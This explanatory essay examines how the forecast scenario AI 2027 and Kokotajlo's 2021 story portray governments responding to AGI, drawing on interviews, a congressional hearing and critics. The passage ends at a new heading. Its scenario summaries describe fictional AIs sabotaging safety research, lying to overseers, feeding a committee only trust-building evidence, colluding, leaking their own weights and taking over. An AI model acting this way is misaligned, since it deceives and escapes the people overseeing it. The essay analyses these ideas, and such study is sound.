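# How AI 2027 and Daniel Kokotajlo portray governments' response to AGI

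## What did Kokotajlo write in 2021, and how did it lead to AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is a forecast in the form of a dated story. It follows a fictional American company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Within months the company builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Governments play a large part in the story. The US government learns late what the company has built, then weighs each choice against the race with China. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had published a shorter story of the same kind in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Enough time has passed to check the earlier story's predictions, including the political ones, against events.

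In 2021 Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that researches AI safety. OpenAI hired him the following year, and he did governance research there on scenario planning, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The job limited how far he could speculate in public, as Alexander recalled in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), and the sequel he had promised in 2021 did not appear. He left in 2024, calling for more openness from the leading AI companies, and founded the non-profit AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Of his co-authors, Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Dean, a Harvard computer science student and former AI policy fellow, forecasts the supply of AI chips. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them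 engaging.

### One year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described his method as writing a history of 2022, then taking it as given and writing a history of 2023, and repeating this until the story reaches some kind of end. The result is a scenario forecast, which describes one plausible path in detail, with each period following from the one before.

The arithmetic works against any such story being right as a whole:

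P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × … × P(2026 given 2022 to 2025)

If, for illustration, each of the five years had a 70% chance of going roughly as Kokotajlo wrote it, given that the earlier years had too, the whole story would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his account. He thought the exercise was worthwhile because writing forwards makes the writer ask at each step what would really happen, whereas most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026) for the magazine Asterisk, he said that some possibilities sound absurd until one writes out the steps and finds that each makes sense, while others stop making sense when written out.

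### Governments in the 2021 story

*What 2026 looks like* is mostly about chatbots, chips and the companies that make them, and governments play a small part in it. Their clearest action is in the 2024 section, where China and the United States are in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. Kokotajlo did not expect this to slow hardware progress much overall, partly because companies would by then be using AI to design chips, which reduces the human talent a chip industry needs.

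The story's other political developments concern persuasion. Russia buys more online propaganda because language models make it cheap, and sets Americans who worry about censorship against those who worry about Russian interference. Western political campaigns train models on polling data to produce content that shifts opinion in a chosen direction. China and some other countries use the same technology "with more gusto". The Chinese Communist Party, pleased with its progress in assimilating Xinjiang and Hong Kong, brings forward its internal estimate of when it can safely annex Taiwan.

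By 2026 in Kokotajlo's story, various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but they are a patchwork and often poorly enforced. Some might cover Facebook but not the New York Times, or advertisers but not political campaigns. The internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each has its own censorship and propaganda, and most people stay inside one of them. Kokotajlo's one general statement about Western governments is that they are "gears-locked, because the politicians are products of this memetic environment", that is, of the ideas circulating around them. People in the story call it a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war. Some technology executives also try to stop their chatbots from saying things that might encourage higher taxes or heavier regulation, and many of their employees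 oppose this.

These rules all concern propaganda. The essay describes no government response to AGI. Nobody in it licenses the training of a large model, inspects an AI company or negotiates a treaty. Only people who already worry about AI risk see something coming, and in the entry for 2023, almost half of them expect some point of no return by 2030.

The story also stops at 2026, before the events that would have shown how governments respond to AGI. Kokotajlo explained why in a later comment under the essay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) dates the comment to December 2022. He had an unfinished draft of 2027, in which AI takes over. He found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, put the earlier years online first, and never finished the draft. Below the comment, a reader objected that governments would never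 fund the gigantic space-based solar collectors that Kokotajlo thought might follow within a few years of takeover. He replied that governments "probably won't have much of a say in the matter".

### How the political predictions turned out

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, but he expected it later than it happened. The restrictions came in late 2022, as Alexander noted in his April 2025 review of the essay. The essay's entry for 2024 describes the battle over chips as already under way without saying when it began, so Kokotajlo may have been off by less than two years.

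The propaganda predictions did much worse. Alexander wrote that the expected surge had not happened. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an independent grading of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024, rated 19 of them fully correct, but five of the seven plainly wrong claims were about 2024, the year with most of the political predictions. The grader spent about an hour on the exercise, relied largely on intuition, and felt that the technical claims had held up better than those about society. Kokotajlo's essay also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election.

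Kokotajlo mostly agrees. In the story, Mormons build a separate conservative internet with its own email, social network and payment system. Commenting on the 2025 grading, he said this "totally didn't happen", though he wondered whether Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social might partly count. By June 2026 he was firmer, telling Collier that he had "basically missed this" because AI propaganda had appeared, but not on the scale he had feared.

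His reasons are tentative. He said his usual answer was that governments, parties and companies had been slower to misuse the technology than he expected, but that he was no longer sure of this. He also thought he had extrapolated too far from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to him to lean left and to moderate content accordingly. That kind of moderation then went out of fashion, and some of the companies came round to Trump while others became more explicitly neutral. Collier also suggested that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give much the same answers on contested questions because they learn from much the same texts, and that developers have found it hard to bias them. Kokotajlo found this plausible but pointed out that a competent attempt to bias a model would be too subtle for outsiders to notice. The people who could measure the effect run bot farms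 or platforms, and they do not publish their findings. He concluded that he was probably wrong overall, with very wide error bars.

The essay gives no test for whether a government is gears-locked, and Kokotajlo and Collier did not grade the claim. The essay's explanation for gears-locked governments is easier to examine. It argues that AI makes persuasion much stronger, that strong persuasion pushes people into a few closed territories, and that politicians come from those territories, so governments cannot act. Kokotajlo now thinks he probably got the first two steps wrong. Therefore, if a Western government fails to deal with AI in 2026, that would not vindicate the essay, at least not without evidence that AI propaganda contributed to the failure.

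A weaker version of the argument might still hold. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that these effects extended trends already years or decades old, and that Americans hardly needed Russian help to become polarised. Ordinary polarisation could be enough to stall a legislature, but then AI is no longer part of the explanation, and the argument becomes a general complaint about American politics. The chip controls are hard to reconcile with either version, since a supposedly paralysed government put sweeping limits on the sale of AI hardware to its main rival. Perhaps Washington acts readily on China and slowly on American companies, but the 2021 essay doesn't explain why. *AI 2027* does attempt an explanation, in which propaganda plays only a small part.

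### From the essay to AI 2027

AI 2027 took more than a year to write. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote most of a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Larsen joined about six months later. The team used the same method as in 2021 but put more work into it, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending. Then they threw the result away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (simulations in which people play governments, companies and AIs) and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance.

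Lifland also described a problem with writing a scenario by choosing the most likely outcome at each step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the scenario will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably did not go far enough. This matters for how AI 2027 portrays government, because a sudden intervention, such as an emergency law or a seizure of data centres, is plausibly this kind of event. Lifland said they tried to write what they thought was most likely for government involvement, at least in broad outline.

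They wrote two endings. They finished the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to a single decision and wrote a "slowdown" ending, asking what would most likely leave humans in control instead. *AI 2027* explicitly warns that neither ending is a recommendation. It aims for predictive accuracy, and its authors reject many of the choices people make in both endings, although they think slowing down is a better choice than racing. (A separate scenario from July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, covers what they want governments to do.) They also tried for some time to write a safer slowdown that did not depend on researchers solving the technical problem in two or three months, but Lifland told Filan that they could not make the necessary geopolitics realistic. That judgement is as much about governments as about AI, and it rests on what five authors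 and their advisers found believable.

The year in the title has caused confusion. At publication, Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, meaning AI better than top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were later because their forecasts included a long tail of slower possibilities. The AI Futures Project records those medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. That summer, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he gave even odds to the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. Compared with the scenario, these later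 dates would give governments months or a few years of extra warning.

Kokotajlo is cautious about how far the 2021 essay's record supports AI 2027. Replying to a comment by Thane (2025), he called the new scenario more toned down, after several authors and many reviewers had cut its odder subplots, but also more speculative, because it has to forecast an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI), while the 2021 essay extended fairly ordinary trends. Most of what the US government does in AI 2027 comes after that explosion has begun. The 2021 predictions that held up were mainly technical, so they lend little support to a forecast of how officials behave.

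### Who plays the President?

The tabletop exercises are the closest thing the AI 2027 team has to an experiment on that question. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), a call for developers, lists the US President, China and the head of a leading AI company as typical roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls sitting opposite a President and a Chief of Staff while he played the AI, whose values he had determined by rolling dice. A facilitator from the team ran the game. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and AI abilities grew at the pace set in the scenario.

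Published accounts of what the government players do are short. The AI Futures Project reports that most sessions end in superintelligence, and that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", ceding power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every session, someone sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have reached a third world war. In the podcast episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, describes a session that Kokotajlo helped to organise, in which the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were relatively benign. So government players are not always passive. But the project, which has run more than 30 sessions, gives no count of how often each thing happened, so it is hard to say whether passive governments were typical.

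A more serious limit is that the exercises cannot test whether governments would become alarmed too late. Every session opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has already built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has already stolen it, so a player in the role of President cannot act in 2026. The designers chose that moment because they think major intervention is unlikely before a company automates the work of a research engineer, and they expect governments to consider extreme moves afterwards. The exercises can still suggest what governments might do once they are alarmed.

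## What does the government do in AI 2027, and why does it act late?

By April 2027, when the tabletop exercises begin, the government in *AI 2027* has already missed its first chances to act. OpenBrain, the American company in the story, builds a series of increasingly capable systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to speed up research on the next. Its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. By the end of 2026, the Department of Defense is paying OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research.

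### From the first briefing to the Oversight Committee

In January 2027 about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, 15 of them in the White House. In February OpenBrain presents it to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials care most about hacking, because thousands of copies of Agent-2 can work at once, each only slightly worse than the best human hackers. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. A staffer drafts a memo with options for the President that range from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers on this are tech industry leaders, who argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to the defence contract, and China steals Agent-2 before the requirements can help. The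 White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

Security also takes up most of the spring. By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what would follow. The defence contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreign employees lose their jobs or their access, and so do people who sympathise with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. The policy removes some of the people most likely to raise an alarm, while one spy keeps reporting to Beijing. Britain's AI Safety Institute is still not informed, because OpenBrain had agreed to share models with it before deployment but had defined deployment as release outside the company.

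In July the other American AI companies, seeing that they can't keep up, ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. It announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, a week after giving it to outside evaluators. One evaluator finds that, with further training on public data, the model can guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon. The government thinks that terrorists who got hold of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI) would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The scenario describes no attempt by the government to delay the release.

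In August, the White House grasps what is happening. It tightens controls on chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. It also draws up plans in case the American lead is threatened. One plan uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors and give them to OpenBrain. Another is to physically attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but officials would rather increase the American lead, and Chinese overtures "lead nowhere".

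In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. It appears to be sabotaging their safety research. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' internal memo to the New York Times, and Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. The White House is already nervous about the speed of events and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands the defence contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which manages OpenBrain. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

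### Why the government is late

The White House knows about Agent-2 within weeks, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. Secrecy mainly keeps everyone else who might act from finding out. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain inform the executive branch because nobody else can stop the company by then. A footnote describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". Lifland gave Filan a related reason, that the company would fare worse if officials later discovered it had been hiding its models. Secrecy prevents a wider response until the October leak. Congress then hears of Agent-4 and starts to investigate the same month, and foreign governments begin to demand a pause.

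The officials who do know are held back by disbelief. By spring they have seen Agent-3, but superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most people in government. When AI was only doubling or tripling the speed of research, they could easily think of it as a set of good personal assistants. The mistake is believable because each briefing describes a system that will be out of date within weeks.

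The government also depends on OpenBrain to tell it whether the systems are safe. In August the President asks whether the AIs are really on America's side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. OpenBrain replies that extensive testing shows they are fully obedient, and the scenario shows no official who could check this. A month later, the company's own researchers find evidence to the contrary. The February decision on nationalisation has the same weakness, because the President takes his advice from the industry he might nationalise.

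By late summer the first two causes mostly no longer apply at the top of government. The President is suspicious of the AIs, but he lets development continue. Fear of losing to China explains this better than anything else in the story. The White House believes that it must keep developing more capable AI or "catastrophically lose", and the theft of Agent-2 makes that belief hard to dismiss. The same fear comes up in October, when the people who want to keep using Agent-4 point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

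Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects hacking to draw governments into AI before biological weapons do. This helps explain why the scenario's officials act as they do. If they first encounter advanced AI as a cyberweapon, a pause looks like letting a rival's automated hackers get ahead. Alexander also sees an advantage in this order, because governments would have to face hard security questions early and might have some regulation in place by the time AI could help make biological weapons. In the scenario, however, most of the measures in place by July are against spies.

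The last cause is that the government oversees OpenBrain through a contract, not a statute. The new security terms in February, the clearances in May and the Committee in October all come through the defence contract. A contract is quick and doesn't need Congress, but it mostly gives the government the powers of a customer, and the Committee includes OpenBrain's own leaders. A statute passed years earlier could have required OpenBrain to disclose its internal models and let independent inspectors test them, which would have reduced both the secrecy and the dependence on assurances. The scenario has no such law, and there is no time to write one once the crisis starts. Alexander reaches the same conclusion, writing that safety would depend on company insiders. He adds that the national security state could object, but that this "doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do". These are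 his own opinions, which his co-authors may not share. The team is also unsure about the legal details and says it chose this type of contract to make the scenario concrete.

### Nine years of research in seven months

Seven months is a short time for a government to take over the management of a large company, but it is late in AI 2027 because the research moves so fast. AI 2027 measures this speed with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 4, one month of work produces what would otherwise take four months. The multiplier is 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. The scenario does not add up the resulting progress, but we can estimate the total by assuming each value holds until the next one.

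| Months in 2027 | Multiplier | Ordinary months of algorithmic progress | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Tightens security and requires clearances |
| June and July | 10 | 2 × 10 = 20 | Leaves OpenBrain free to continue when rivals ask for regulation |
| August | 25 | 1 × 25 = 25 | Restricts chip exports and plans for war, seizure of data centres and a treaty |
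| September | 50 | 1 × 50 = 50 | Nothing that the scenario describes |
| **Total** | | **107, or about nine years** | |

OpenBrain makes 107 months of ordinary progress between March and the Committee's creation, nearly half of it in September. If the White House had set up the Committee at the start of August, OpenBrain would have made only 32 months of progress by then. OpenBrain makes 8 months of progress during a two-month delay in the spring, but 75 during August and September, so officials who respond at a constant speed fall further behind as the year goes on.

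The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. Counting both halves gives a total of (107 + 7) ÷ 2 = 57 months, or a little under five years. The multiplier also measures relative speed, so if ordinary research would have run into diminishing returns after several years, AI-assisted research runs into them sooner.

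The multipliers are guesses. *AI 2027* says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to one that is vastly better, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. If everything went five times slower, the seven months would become almost three years. Congress could pass a law in that time, and disbelief would be harder to sustain. The government's lateness therefore depends largely on the forecast of a fast takeoff.

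### China moves first and gains little

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says both governments start taking AI seriously around early 2027, but the scenario itself has China doing so in mid-2026, more than half a year before OpenBrain's February briefing. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to commit to AI. He begins to nationalise Chinese AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a huge, heavily guarded data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips. By August 2027 DeepCent is using almost all of China's AI computing power, while the American companies are still competing with one another.

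Centralisation helps China protect its data centres from American cyberattacks, but it doesn't produce more chips. In August China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and American companies together have 70%. Even with the stolen Agent-2, DeepCent's multiplier is 10 when OpenBrain's is 25. State control doesn't make China more careful either. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, and the party leadership orders the company to adopt a quick fix that doesn't work. The scenario is therefore hard to read as an argument that the United States should have nationalised OpenBrain in February. An earlier takeover by officials with the same fear of losing the race might have changed very little.

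China's interest in a treaty also comes from weakness. It approaches American diplomats in August because it is behind, and they see no reason to stop while America is ahead. In October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. These governments have no leverage over OpenBrain, and America's allies have only just learned that it had been showing them obsolete models. In the race ending, China tries again in November, when the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions. He fears an American attempt at regime change, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

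In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead by being cautious. By December the US and China have similar AIs, but this doesn't bring a deal any sooner. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Neither government wants to be seen as giving in, and neither trusts the technical means of checking on the other, so they do nothing.

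### One committee, two votes

AI 2027 splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The Committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse either result. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears. It doesn't specify how the government officials voted as opposed to the company leaders, so it isn't clear whether the government's presence on the Committee makes any difference.

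After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the Committee stop and what would make it more trusting, and it supplies only evidence that builds trust. By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and most of them do so for hours a day. Its advice is better than any human's, but it slants that advice and trades favours, telling one politician what another might want in return for support.

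An appendix to *AI 2027* notes that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is safe and are worried about China. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and both countries hand more of their armed forces to AI. A year later the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them. The successor serves the AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. Until then the government keeps functioning and approves almost every step.

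In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, finds proof that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. Congress approves some payments for workers who have lost their jobs. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The President still needs the companies' cooperation, and their leaders agree not to sue and to accept token payments in return for places in the merged project.

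This version of the government soon stops being cautious. By February 2028 OpenBrain has safer models and is gaining a lead again. One of them, Safer-3, gives the President three options on China: do nothing, race to win or make a deal. He chooses to race. The treaty comes in July, and AIs again negotiate it. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to its American counterpart that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two agree on a public treaty as cover for the real one. The American AI reports this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story.

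Both endings therefore include an arms race, officials who rely on AI advice and a treaty that AIs write. They differ in that the American AI is on its government's side only in the slowdown ending. The vote to slow down makes that possible but doesn't ensure it, and Lifland told Filan that even in this ending the people involved could not be very confident that things would go well.

The slowdown also leaves very few people in charge. The enlarged Committee, which nobody elected as a body, has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. To prevent plots, all members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AIs. In the 2028 election, the Committee gives both main parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of principle and partly because someone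 might otherwise tell the press. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. An appendix considers it plausible that the Committee later gives up its power, and also that it stays in power permanently.

*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. It presents the slowdown as its authors' best guess at how people might muddle through, with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Their later recommendations would distribute control much more widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, require AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

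## What do critics, officials and the authors themselves say about the depiction?

Most critics of *AI 2027* have argued about its timelines, as Vitalik Buterin noted in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Of those who directly address government, some expect a real government to step in sooner than the fictional one, while others doubt that it would manage even as much.

### Would a real government act sooner?

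In *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, the pseudonymous writer shanzson expects at least one event during the race to reveal how dangerous misaligned AI is, after which the United States and the rest of the world would regulate it heavily and almost ban it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that disasters lead governments to respond this way. Commenting under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a forum post about Buterin's essay, he pointed out that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous to study them. A commenter under another forum post, *AGI probably not 2027*, thought the story's executive branch already had implausible foresight, but admitted that anger about American tariffs might be clouding this judgement.

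An early 2026 variant of the scenario adds a warning event. Its author wrote it while working with the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose what happens. In this version, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. In the early summer of 2027, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. Protests follow, and the White House puts more federal staff into oversight posts at all three companies. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for testing, and approves $1.5 billion for safety research.

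When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's AIs to test each other under the department's supervision. The results are ambiguous, but he shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. He then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, whose AI looks more trustworthy. In the original, Congress does nothing about OpenBrain until October, and the President uses the same law to make the company bigger.

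This more competent government still loses control of events. Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal it, and in November it leaks its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including India, Brazil and Russia. The United States offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that agree to inspections, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. Then Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. The leading AIs negotiate a treaty and a separate deal that leaves humans a quarter of the resources in space. The author was surprised by how much this resembled the slowdown ending.

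The variant can't isolate the effect of a better government, because it also adds rival companies, makes alignment slightly easier and has Agent-4 fight back. But it shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland find it plausible that Congress could legislate months earlier and Agent-4 could still escape. Much of the government's improvement also comes from consulting a trustworthy AI, Elaris's Elara-3, which is on its developers' side and persuades the White House not to ignore the nuclear threats.

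Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks real officials could have that kind of help. He proposes giving people AIs that are loyal to them and check what other AIs tell them. He concedes that getting everyone to use one would be very hard on the scenario's schedule, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the decisions. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He said academics or a minor company might manage it in 2028, but by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 could obstruct them, for instance through regulation. So the two disagree more about whether anyone outside the leading company would have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the company's own than about how gullible officials are.

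The claim that officials would find superintelligence hard to believe in is easier to check. In June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI, and the transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mentions neither *AI 2027* nor Kokotajlo. Several members nevertheless raised the scenario's main worries:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI that has escaped human control. He said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.
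- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked how the United States could make use of automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same. Mark Beall, who helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, answered that an AI able to build its own successors was the "very clear red line in which the danger starts".
- Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or the United States itself might lose control of an advanced system.

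The idea was familiar in Congress well before the point when officials struggle with it in AI 2027, though one committee is a small part of the government and asking a question doesn't commit anyone to act.

The hearing looks more like the scenario in the government's dependence on industry, because a member of Congress asked about regulating AI companies and got his answer from a co-founder of one. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. Clark had told the same hearing that he expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months. He did support some oversight, and asked Congress to pay for more federal testing of AI models.

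### Is the race with China realistic?

Chinese theft is probably the least disputed part of the race. Kokotajlo has said security experts at major AI companies tell him that China has probably already penetrated those companies. At the hearing, Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, called China a "fast follower" that takes in other countries' innovations and improves on them, and said the Chinese state was directing massive resources into AI. Mahnken was not commenting on the scenario, but his remarks fit its broad picture. They leave open whether China could steal a leading model at the crucial moment, or would put most of its new chips into one project.

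In AI 2027's race ending, China offers concessions partly because it fears misalignment. Mahnken, however, told the committee that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China. If he is right, the scenario gives Washington a chance to negotiate that it would not have in reality.

AI 2027's depiction of Washington as reluctant to slow down is well supported. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to him to conflict, and asked whether too much attention to safety could cost America the race. "Absolutely," Mahnken answered. Clark disagreed, arguing that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, called for an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions, but he thought it would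 be hard to regulate from behind and that the United States had to win first. The officials in AI 2027 reason the same way when they put off a treaty to extend their lead.

Beall came closest to breaking with this. He described two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time" as superintelligence approaches. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he would consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

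Buterin disputed the assumption that centralisation makes anyone safer. He argued that a single dominant AI leaves everyone else unable to respond if it turns out to be misaligned, and that the danger grows if the armed forces absorb it. Kokotajlo agreed that building one such "hegemon" should not be treated as the only way forward, but he doubted that competition would save people, because a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought a six-month gap might be fine, since building physical infrastructure takes years. He also thought Buterin's argument was a reason not to merge the companies into one project. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that.

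### Does the story encourage racing?

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, argues that AI 2027's smooth, detailed story makes its outcomes look inevitable and gives readers little idea of where a different decision would have helped. She thinks it underrates coordination between countries, and contrasts it with climate policy, where institutions and incentives are central. She also finds it bleak that humanity's fate depends on two committee members changing sides, and thinks this is too neat a picture of power. Her interviewer draws a comparison with war games, where analysts who assume that a country wants to escalate will read whatever it does as confirmation, and their response can then cause the escalation they expected.

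Kokotajlo had already replied to Huang online. By her account, he said that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said that policy recommendations would come later, and that people would understand them better once they saw where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence in private. Huang thought that he probably underrated his influence and that the team could have waited and published the forecast and the recommendations together. The recommendations took another 15 months. *AI 2027* does say that it is a forecast and that its authors hope it won't come true, but Huang's concern is with its effect on readers rather than its authors' intentions.

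A pessimistic forecast doesn't have to make people race. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, treats the race ending as the realistic one and says the slowdown ending would need a series of miracles. It concludes that people should push hard to slow AI down.

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who also interviewed Kokotajlo that month for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), that he had read AI 2027. In the interview, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, Vance did not rule out a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, but he worried that China might not pause as well. Zvi Mowshowitz was impressed, writing in *AI #117*, an edition of his AI newsletter, that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

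Vance shares the worry that keeps the fictional President from stopping, but he probably didn't get it from *AI 2027*. American politicians were talking about an AI arms race long before the scenario came out, and Moulton reminded the House hearing that he had warned of one in a newspaper article two years earlier. The scenario adds to this familiar argument the possibility that the winner also loses control. Vance at least took the idea of a pause seriously, though one interview can't show whether the scenario changed his mind.

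### Could governments reach a deal?

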